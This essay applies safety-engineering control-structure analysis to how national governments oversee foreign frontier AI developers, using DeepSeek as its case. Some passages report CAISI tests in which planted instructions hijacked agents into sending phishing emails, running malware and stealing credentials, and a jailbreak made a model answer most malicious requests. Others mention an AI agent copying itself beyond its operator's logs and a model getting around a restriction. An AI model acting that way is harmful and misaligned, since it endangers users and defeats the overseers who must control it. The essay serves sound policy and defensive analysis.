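# Foreign frontier AI developers in national models of AI oversight

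## Control structures, system boundaries and the three places for a foreign developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to oversee the developers they can reach. California and the European Union, for example, both require developers to assess the most serious risks of their models. A developer in a rival state is harder to oversee because its staff and computers are outside the jurisdiction of other countries' courts and its government may not cooperate. Yet people abroad can use its models within hours of a release.

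Anyone who maps one country's oversight of frontier AI must decide where to place a foreign developer. Such a map, called a control structure, records who constrains whom, by what actions, and on the basis of what information. It can show a foreign developer as an outside disturbance, as a competitor whose progress weakens safety at home, or, if the map covers several states, as one of the things being controlled. The choice matters because a map that omits part of the system will also omit the policies that act on that part.

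### STAMP and STPA

Control structures come from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses them in STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her account of why accidents happen, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argues that many accidents involve no failed part, and objects to older methods because they describe an accident as a chain of failures. In one such chain, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and the tank bursts, and engineers look for a link to break.

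In Washington state, a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry with their engines off, the device disabled them, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who describe the case in their practitioners' handbook, trace such accidents to the interaction between parts. STAMP therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the necessary limits on how the parts behave and interact.

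STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis built on that account. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and where the system ends, and then draws the control structure. The third step is to look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as an order that comes too late or never comes, and the fourth is to work out how each could happen. The position of a foreign developer depends on the first two steps. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, report that in comparative trials STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, and many more. Their claim concerns the search for causes within a system, so it is of little help in deciding how large the system should be.

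Leveson applies the approach to institutions as well as machines. Her general diagram for a regulated American industry has the legislature at the top, followed by regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations, then company management, and finally the physical process. Control in this sense includes insurance, workplace culture and self-interest as well as commands. Leveson does not regard government regulation as essential. She would prefer that companies take responsibility for safety, since they directly control design and operations, and that government step in where companies will not or cannot.

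### One control loop

Every control structure is built from loops between a controller and a controlled process. When a regulator tries to prevent a frontier model from causing a disaster, the regulator is the controller and the developer's work on its models is the controlled process. The regulator takes a control action by requiring the developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and to report serious incidents. If a model in internal use later gets around a restriction, the developer files an incident report, which is feedback. The report changes the regulator's understanding of the developer's safeguards, which engineers call the regulator's process model. The regulator then decides whether to tighten the rule, order a correction or leave things alone, and the loop repeats.

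The developer is a controlled process to the controllers above it, and it also controls its own engineers and models. On a diagram, arrows for control actions point down and arrows for feedback point up. Controllers at the same level may exchange information without either having authority over the other.

An arrow on the diagram shows that a control channel exists or is planned, not that the party at the other end will comply. The channel may carry false information or carry it too late. Standards, for example, can take years to write, by which time the technology has changed. The channels have gaps even in a developer's home country. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the control structure of a generic frontier laboratory from published safety frameworks and enacted laws. Four control actions, including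 incident reporting and the power to pause or restrict a deployment, had no named person or body to carry them out. The study acknowledges that laboratories may have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider cannot verify this.

*Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions that must hold for a controller to control anything. The list comes from earlier work, and writers on the subject usually credit it to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

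- **Goal:** the controller has an aim, such as keeping a temperature below a limit or keeping untested models off the market.
- **Action:** the controller can affect the state of the process.
- **Model:** the controller has, or contains, a model of the process, good enough to estimate what an action would do.
- **Observability:** the controller can find out what state the process is in.

The regulator in the example has a goal set by its statute and can act through rules and penalties, but its model and its observations depend heavily on what the developer tells it. Control often fails at these two points. The Mars Polar Lander's software was able to act, but its model was wrong. It treated a false signal from the landing legs as proof of touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators ordered a valve to move and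 received a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve, which had not moved. A regulator that receives a published safety framework but cannot check the safeguards it describes is in a similar position.

The four conditions are useful for analysing foreign developers because a government can meet some without meeting others. It may have a clear goal and a strong means of influence but almost no view inside the developer's laboratory.

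### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The analyst must decide where the system ends before drawing any control loops. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, so the analyst also chooses its boundary. They advise including the parts over which the system's designers have "some control" and treating the rest as environment.

They use a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between a loss and a hazard. Whether people die in an accident may depend on a release of radioactive material, how near the closest city is, and which way the wind blows. The plant's engineers can control the release, but they can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is. The deaths are the loss, an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The release is the hazard, a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside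 conditions, such as wind blowing toward the city. If the wind blows out to sea, there may be no loss, but the hazard that the engineers were responsible for preventing has still occurred.

This usage is narrower than the everyday one. Pilots may call a mountain in their path a hazard, but for Leveson the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to the mountain. By the same reasoning, a foreign laboratory outside the boundary of a national model cannot be a hazard, however dangerous its products. The analyst has to name a domestic condition that national authorities could prevent. One candidate is hospitals and power companies operating without defences against attacks that a freely available model has made easier. Defining the hazard this way suggests policies aimed at the hospitals and power companies rather than the laboratory.

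A system's boundary can also move while the physical facts stay the same, because it depends on which of them somebody has the job of controlling. In Leveson's example of a chemical plant, the designers have no power over where people live, and a plant built far from any town may have neighbours twenty years later. The designers therefore treat the neighbours as part of the environment. A local government can use zoning to control where people live, so an analysis that includes the local government brings housing inside the system, along with evacuation and medical care.

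The advice only partly settles where to place a foreign developer. In a national model, whose boundary is one country's jurisdiction, the laboratory seems to belong outside. But "some control" has no threshold, and a government that cannot order a foreign laboratory to test its models may still be able to keep the laboratory's products off the market or restrict the chips it buys. Placing foreign laboratories outside the boundary is also politically tempting. Leveson holds designers responsible only for the factors within their control, including those assigned to them from above, so a government that draws the boundary this way excuses itself from influencing these laboratories, though it must still prepare for what they release.

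### Where studies of AI have drawn the boundary

Several researchers have applied STAMP and STPA to AI, mostly to small systems. Carlucci and colleagues set the boundary at the developer's own organisation and treat society as a stakeholder one level up. The theft of a model is a loss of intellectual property for the company but may mean uncontrolled proliferation for society, and they argue that an analysis mixing the two levels would be too diffuse to yield usable requirements. This is a fair argument for a study of coding agents inside one firm, but the boundary excludes other laboratories, domestic or foreign.

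*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines particular products and uses: a sepsis warning for premature infants, an insulin controller, and image generators for storyboards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper covers only a simple type of control system and lists several types that its framework does not yet fully address, including systems with no single controller. Two rival states, each with its own laboratories and no authority above them, would form such a system.

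In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) mapped the oversight of a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Their control structure extends to the level of the state, running from the caseworker through the city council and the interior ministry to both houses of the national parliament. They asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations to correct a draft map, and the corrections differed by group. Municipal staff added political bodies, while civil society staff added routes for complaint and asked who held the program's private developer to account. The exercise had too few participants to show how such groups differ in general, but it shows how much a control structure depends on who draws it.

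The widest structure is in a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*. Its author had worked on risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where the team started from Leveson's general diagram. The essay's simplified version has an AI agent and its user at the bottom, then research and deployment, then company leadership, and at the top "society", which covers regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. It allows for several companies within a single society.

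No published STAMP or STPA study of AI appears to include a foreign frontier developer in its control structure. This is understandable, since Leveson's template ends at a national legislature and most of the studies cover a single product or organisation. An analyst who wants to include a foreign developer therefore has no model to copy and must work from the definitions.

### The three roles

A foreign developer treated as a **disturbance** is outside the national boundary, and its models enter the country as an influence that does not depend on what national controllers do. Those controllers can block, absorb or prepare for the effects, as a plant's designers allow for wind.

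As a **competitor**, the foreign developer also lies outside the boundary, but it affects safety because domestic companies and officials may put less effort into safety when a rival is close or ahead. This can cause harm even if nobody in the country uses the foreign model.

In a global model, the system boundary includes several states and their laboratories, and the foreign developer is a **controlled process** inside it. The developer's own government or an international body acts as the controller, constraining the developer through control actions and learning about it through feedback.

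A laboratory can have more than one of these roles at once. It can be a disturbance to a hospital's security staff and a competitor to a nearby company, and its own government may control it. Governments do not use these labels, so calling a ban or an export rule a response to a disturbance is an interpretation, and another analyst could reasonably classify it differently. Carlucci and colleagues likewise acknowledge that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures.

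### DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, owned and funded it. It became widely known abroad in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, which performed close to the leading American reasoning models of the time. It has since released more models, up to V4 and V4.1 in 2026. DeepSeek is a good test of the three roles because Western responses to it have varied. Several governments banned its app from official devices, while American companies and politicians treated it as a rival. Throughout, it has also answered to the Chinese government.

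DeepSeek also publishes these models with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, and can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer so gives up two of the four conditions, action and observability, over every copy that leaves its servers. The 2026 essay describes a similar loss when an AI agent copies itself beyond the reach of its operator's logs, though a developer that publishes weights releases the copies deliberately. Control over DeepSeek, by Beijing or anyone else, would therefore have to take effect before a release.

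## The foreign developer as an outside disturbance

An analyst who treats DeepSeek as a disturbance can write domestic risk as a function of two variables:

x = f(u, d)

In the model x = f(u, d), x is the risk of a loss inside the country, u is domestic policy, and d is the supply of foreign models, including their abilities, safeguards and prices. Treating the foreign developer as an outside disturbance assumes that d stays the same when u changes. Under this assumption, replacing policy u₀ with u₁ lowers risk by f(u₀, d) − f(u₁, d), and officials do not need to predict how a foreign developer such as DeepSeek will react.

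Although d is assumed to be independent of domestic policy, policy can still change how much harm a given supply of models causes, just as a stronger roof reduces the damage from the same storm. The value of d can also change over time, as DeepSeek keeps releasing new models. The assumption is only that domestic policy does not cause these changes.

### From a foreign release to a domestic hazard

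A hazard must lie inside the system boundary, so a national model can include "federal agencies run unvetted models on sensitive data" as a hazard but not "DeepSeek releases a model." The first condition involves agencies that the government directs, and it leads to a loss if, for example, a foreign intelligence service obtains the data.

The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint that agencies must not run unvetted models on sensitive data. A department with authority over the agencies could enforce this with a ban and use a list of the software in use as feedback. The ban can fail, for example, if it comes after staff have pasted confidential records into a model, or if it covers one developer's models but not another's.

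An unvetted American model would create the same hazard as an unvetted Chinese one, so a government that bans only foreign models needs another reason, such as a foreign law that gives officials access to the developer's servers.

A government that cannot stop a foreign model's release can still keep the model out of the systems it wants to protect, measure the model early and prepare for its effects, or design those systems to withstand the worst model that might plausibly arrive. US policy toward DeepSeek can be interpreted as including some of each.

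### Keeping the models out

US government bodies began banning DeepSeek from their devices within days of R1's release, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) recounts. On 24 January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", even privately. Four days later the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on Pentagon networks, after reports that staff had used it on government devices for about two days. Over the next two weeks NASA, the House of Representatives and the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia also imposed limits.

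The limits varied in scope. NASA's covered its data as well as its devices, so staff could not upload agency material to DeepSeek from any computer. Virginia's extended to contractors who used state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. By March the Commerce Department had told staff not to "download, view, access" anything related to DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *US Commerce Department Bans China's DeepSeek On Government Devices* (2025). Australia, South Korea and Taiwan also restricted official use.

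For the next year and a half, most American civilian agencies made their own decisions about DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then set a single rule for all of them in Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July 2026, and DHS made it public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June, but most accounts give the July date.

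DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that reviews risks in the technology the government buys and recommends orders against particular suppliers. The council's procedural rule commits it to explain in each recommendation why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies, and the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence can issue them for military and intelligence systems.

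DHS therefore had to give reasons beyond DeepSeek's nationality. It argued that DeepSeek keeps servers in China, where the government has extensive legal access to private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts, and officials' prompts could reach Chinese authorities. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware, and cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app.

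Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. An agency that downloaded the weights and ran them on an isolated server would send no prompts to China, though it would still face any flaws in the model. The order covers DeepSeek's products in both cases.

Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the order as quoted in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must make a reasonable search for such products, including those from subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days. These reports serve as feedback and may reveal software that an agency did not know it was using.

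The clause may be hard to enforce. In ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam says the language is broad and raises questions about where software comes from. A vendor may not know that a supplier built its product by retraining and renaming a DeepSeek model. The military and intelligence orders are narrower on this point, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

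An agency can ask DHS to exempt it entirely, exempt a particular activity, or allow more time. It must give a compelling justification, such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe any alternative steps it will take to reduce the risk. Agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order being issued. Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public notice. An agency that learned from a contractor in November that one of its tools relied on DeepSeek would have missed the deadline.

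Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order. Mint names Snowflake, Vercel and OpenRouter among the American technology companies that use its models in their services. Washington had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October 2026, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The order also names no other Chinese developer, so an agency that removes DeepSeek could replace it with Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen without breaching the order. CyberScoop observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The order therefore removes only one source of the hazard, the use of unvetted models on sensitive data.

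Exclusion also does not stop people from using a DeepSeek model against the government. A criminal can download the weights, run the model at home and use it to attack an agency that has removed every DeepSeek product from its own computers.

### Measuring the models early

A government can learn what a foreign model does even if it cannot change the model. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China.

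CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, with its largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks.

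The security results are more useful for preparation. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

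These results concern different hazards. Hijacking endangers organisations that give a DeepSeek agent access to their email or passwords, and they can protect themselves by limiting that access or choosing another model. Jailbreaking mainly helps people who already want to do harm, and their victims may never have used DeepSeek.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 lagged the American frontier by about eight months. V4 performed roughly as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures implied that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old.

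To place models on a single scale, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, then compared the trend of the best Chinese models with that of the best American ones over time. A gain of 200 points on its published scale triples the odds of solving a task.

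V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, and Opus 4.6 would solve about 75%.

CAISI took precautions against a biased result. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks the suite includes:

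| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
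| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |

V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, apart from one point on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by a wide margin on three benchmarks, and outsiders cannot fully check two of them because the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public. Keeping tasks private does prevent developers from training models on them. For the third, a cyber benchmark, CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, and this was the only cyber benchmark in the published V4 results, so the estimated score has a large effect on the overall result.

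A different mix of tasks could therefore yield a lag well below eight months, as DeepSeek's own selection did. Readers may also doubt CAISI's impartiality, since NIST describes the centre as part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason for independent teams to repeat the measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

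The lag estimate is still useful because it gives defenders a warning period. If freely downloadable Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months, a power company can test its defences against today's American models and expect attackers to have similar abilities within about that time, with no provider monitoring their use. However, the lag for a particular skill may differ from the average. Someone preparing for cyberattacks needs to know the lag in cyber ability, which mathematics scores do little to predict.

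A model's abilities are also easier to forecast than its safety. People can use an American model to predict what a Chinese model will be able to do, but not how easily an attacker will hijack it. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered capability and cost and reported no hijacking or jailbreak tests, so CAISI's security figures for DeepSeek describe models from 2025.

Excluding a foreign developer's models from government systems can make them harder for the government to test. CAISI, which belongs to a civilian department, ran DeepSeek's V4 on cloud servers. Under the July 2026 order's wording, it would seem to need an exception to test DeepSeek's next model on government systems. The council's rule allows exceptions for specific activities, and testing is an obvious candidate.

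### Designing for the worst case

A government that cannot choose which foreign models become available in its country can assume, when designing its systems, that an attacker has a capable model with no working safeguards. This is a reasonable assumption for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

Part of the DHS order follows this approach. Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek products, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic into and out of their networks, keep better logs, strengthen controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. These measures would also help against a hijacked American agent or a human intruder. They do not require anyone to correctly identify which products contain a DeepSeek model, a requirement that weakens the third-party clause.

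The measures are voluntary, however, and DHS recommends them only for the period of removal. The order does not cover hospitals or power companies, although an attacker with a downloaded model could reach them as easily as they could reach a federal agency. A government that took the worst case seriously would spend more on defending such organisations and less on establishing where each model came from.

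Under this approach, strict limits on what an AI agent can read or send make it less useful, and an organisation pays for its defences even if no attack comes. Measurement can reduce these drawbacks by showing which threats are realistic. CAISI's hijacking tests, for example, give an agency reason to keep login credentials away from its agents before it spends money on less likely dangers.

The three responses can also substitute for one another. For example, an agency that wants an exception to the DeepSeek order must explain how it would otherwise reduce the risk. If DHS agrees, the agency keeps the model and relies on its own defences.

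### Whether domestic policy changes the supply

All three responses take the supply of foreign models as given, which is doubtful for the United States. Chinese developers have relied on American chips and on the outputs of American models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how the government and American companies are restricting both. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, the Associated Press reports in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). If such rules work, a change in US policy, u, changes the supply of foreign models, d, and an analysis that assumes the two are independent cannot represent this effect.

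A developer may also change its behaviour to keep or regain customers. Under the procurement council's rule, a supplier that faces an exclusion order receives notice and has 30 days to object. The council can withdraw its recommendation if the supplier has reduced the risk enough. The procedure therefore allows for a foreign company to respond to domestic policy, which an outside disturbance such as a storm cannot do. DeepSeek may have little interest in selling to American agencies, but a company with more business at stake could move its servers or fix its app.

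Dependence can be written into the calculation. Suppose a policy changes from u₀ to u₁ and the supply of foreign models changes from d₀ to d₁ as a result. The total change in risk is then

Δx = [f(u₁, d₀) − f(u₀, d₀)] + [f(u₁, d₁) − f(u₁, d₀)]

The first bracketed expression is the policy's direct effect at home. The second is its effect through the foreign developer, which is zero if d does not change. Chip controls aim to make this second effect negative by slowing the developer down. It could also be positive, for instance if a ban led a developer to give up on foreign customers and spend less on the safeguards those customers wanted.

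### Leakage

Use of foreign models can change even when their supply stays the same. A safety rule that makes domestic models slower, more expensive or more restrictive may lead some users to switch to foreign models that the rule does not cover. Economists call this leakage, a term they use most often for factories moving abroad to escape emissions limits.

In an invented example, AI creates 100 units of risk in a country, 70 from domestic models and 30 from foreign ones. A new rule removes 10 units from the domestic models. Some users then switch to an unregulated foreign model, which adds 4 units.

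| | Before the rule | Expected without switching | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic models | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Foreign models | 30 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 94 |

The rule lowers risk by 6 units instead of 10, a leakage rate of 40%. It is still worth having if its costs are low enough. If switching added more than 10 units of risk, the rule would make the country less safe.

DeepSeek offers the same model at the same price throughout this example, so d is constant and still fits the definition of a disturbance. The amount of harm can change even when supply is constant, because it also depends on users' choices. An analyst can account for this by including those choices in f, the function that turns policy and supply into risk. They are easy to forget when a diagram shows DeepSeek only as an arrow from outside.

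The 4 units depend on how many users switch and how much risk each one adds. For example, 20 companies that each add 0.2 units would produce a total of 4. CAISI's hijacking results suggest that the added risk could be substantial for a company that uses AI agents, although a result 12 times worse in a simulation does not mean 12 times as much harm in practice. A few people seeking help with attacks could also account for most of the leakage. Someone whose request an American model refuses has a stronger reason to switch than an office worker does, and R1-0528 answered nearly all such requests after a common jailbreak.

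Good evidence shows that users switch to foreign models, but it suggests that they do so because of price. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that American users choose DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models because they are cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

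Chinese users have moved in the opposite direction. TechRadar cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on resellers who offer access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price. The resellers advertise openly, while China's Ministry of State Security warns of the security risks of such services. This is closer to leakage, since users get around restrictions on access, but price again seems to matter a great deal.

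These cases show that switching models is easy and that many people will do it to save money, but none shows users leaving a domestic model because of a safety rule. A rule that raised the price of domestic models would probably cause some leakage, while a rule that required developers to report incidents might cause almost none, since customers would hardly notice it. A direct test would compare the use of foreign models before and after a safety rule took effect, both in the place it covered and in similar places without one.

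### Short periods and small states

A defender of the disturbance role can reply that treating the developer as independent is often a good approximation. When the Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, R1 was already available to download, so nothing American officials did that week could have changed its abilities or safeguards. Chip controls work more slowly, by affecting how much computing power a developer has for later models.

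The approximation is also reasonable for a small state. A country that makes no advanced chips and has few potential customers for DeepSeek cannot expect to change what the company releases, whatever rules it adopts. The same is true of a hospital or a city government. Their officials would waste effort by planning to influence a foreign model. The approximation is least reasonable for the United States, because it controls access to chips that Chinese developers want.

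This reply works for the supply of models but not for their use. A small country's residents can switch to a foreign model as easily as anyone else, and they may have few domestic models to choose from. Switching is also quick. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States in the same month that R1 appeared, and Pentagon staff were using it before their security officials blocked it. A government planning for the next few weeks can safely ignore its influence on DeepSeek, but it still needs to monitor what its people install.

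## Partial control: market access, chips and access to American models

DeepSeek responds to some foreign governments. It has rewritten its privacy policy for South Korea and added warnings in Italian to its chatbot. Its founder has also complained that American export rules keep it short of chips.

How much a government can control depends on what it wants to change. It may want to change the product that people in its country use, the inputs to a new model, such as chips, or the training itself, including the safety tests before a release. A government can have a clear goal in all three cases, but the other three conditions for control vary:

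| | Action | Model of the process | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in one country | Strong if the developer wants to stay in the market | Good, since most rules concern visible features | Good, since officials can open the app and read its terms |
| Inputs to training | Strong for the United States, weak for most others | Uncertain, since nobody knows exactly how much ability a lost chip costs | Partial, since chips and accounts can pass through intermediaries |
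| Training itself | Very weak | Poor | Little beyond what the developer publishes |

These ratings are an interpretation of DeepSeek's case. A foreign developer with offices and paying customers abroad would be easier to control.

### Four regulators and one chatbot

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, to ask how it handled personal data. According to the authority's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

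The authority found that the app was gone, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so the authority rejected DeepSeek's argument and ordered the company to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also found that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires.

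DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the order, though news reports usually say that Italy blocked it, as a Reuters list of national measures in Newsmax does. The authority's questions may well have prompted the withdrawal, and the order was aimed at the service that remained. Disobeying the order could bring fines and criminal penalties, though these are hard to impose on a company in China.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in 2025 over the chatbot's invented facts, known as hallucinations. DeepSeek's only warning to users was that answers were "for reference only", and it had not translated this into Italian. The authority acted under consumer law. It treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the service is free, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*.

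The case ended with binding commitments in a decision of 16 December 2025, which Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes. DeepSeek, which had denied any plan to enter Italy less than a year earlier, agreed to place a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, show another when users ask about law, medicine or money, and translate its terms of use. It had 90 days to do so.

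DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training on specialised questions and answers, and giving the finished model access to reliable sources. On paper, an Italian consumer authority influenced how a Chinese laboratory trains its models. Officials can check a warning by opening the app, but they cannot see how DeepSeek filters its data. DeepSeek had already told them that it was continuously improving its data, so it may have promised little that it was not already planning to do.

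The authority made no finding of infringement and closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot NOVA AI (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). It therefore applied much the same standard to a European company and two foreign ones.

South Korea obtained more specific changes. In February 2025, its Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek fix its privacy practices and suspend its service in the meantime, and DeepSeek agreed. The app was removed from Korean app stores on 15 February, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it (Fortune, 2025).

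The commission had found that DeepSeek was sending data, including the full text of users' prompts, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The recipients included Volcano Engine (Volcengine), an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance (MLex, *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers*, 2025). DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required entire prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. In March, the company had begun letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

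Downloads resumed on 28 April. The new privacy policy had a section for Korea that listed four foreign recipients of user data, three of them in China, and stated that users could refuse the transfers. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance of the commission's recommendations. The commission had also asked DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred and to find and delete children's data, but deletion on servers in China is much harder to confirm than a new privacy policy.

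On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to stop transferring German users' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, or remove its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not have collected the fine in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore.

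The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection turned to Apple and Google instead. The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, which the platform must then assess. On 27 June she notified both companies that the app was illegal because of its data transfers (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Her office's *Jahresbericht 2025* reports that both refused to remove it and that she planned to complain through the platforms' own procedures. If that failed, she could try an out-of-court settlement body.

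A notice of this kind leaves the decision to the platform. The commissioner could reach Apple and Google, but she could not issue them a binding order. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether the two companies should judge complicated data protection disputes, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country and stay legal in another.

Korea probably succeeded where Berlin failed because its requests were easier to meet. DeepSeek could satisfy most of them by changing its app and documents and ending one unnecessary transfer, and it could still send user data to China. Berlin objected to DeepSeek storing user data in China, where the commissioner says foreign users lack effective legal remedies. The company could not change Chinese law, so it would have had to store German data elsewhere or leave the German market.

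Regulators have more power over a company with more to lose. In July 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for doing too little to prevent the sale of illegal products, according to *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026). AliExpress can lose European sales if it ignores the Commission. DeepSeek has less to lose because it gives its chatbot away and has no establishment in the EU.

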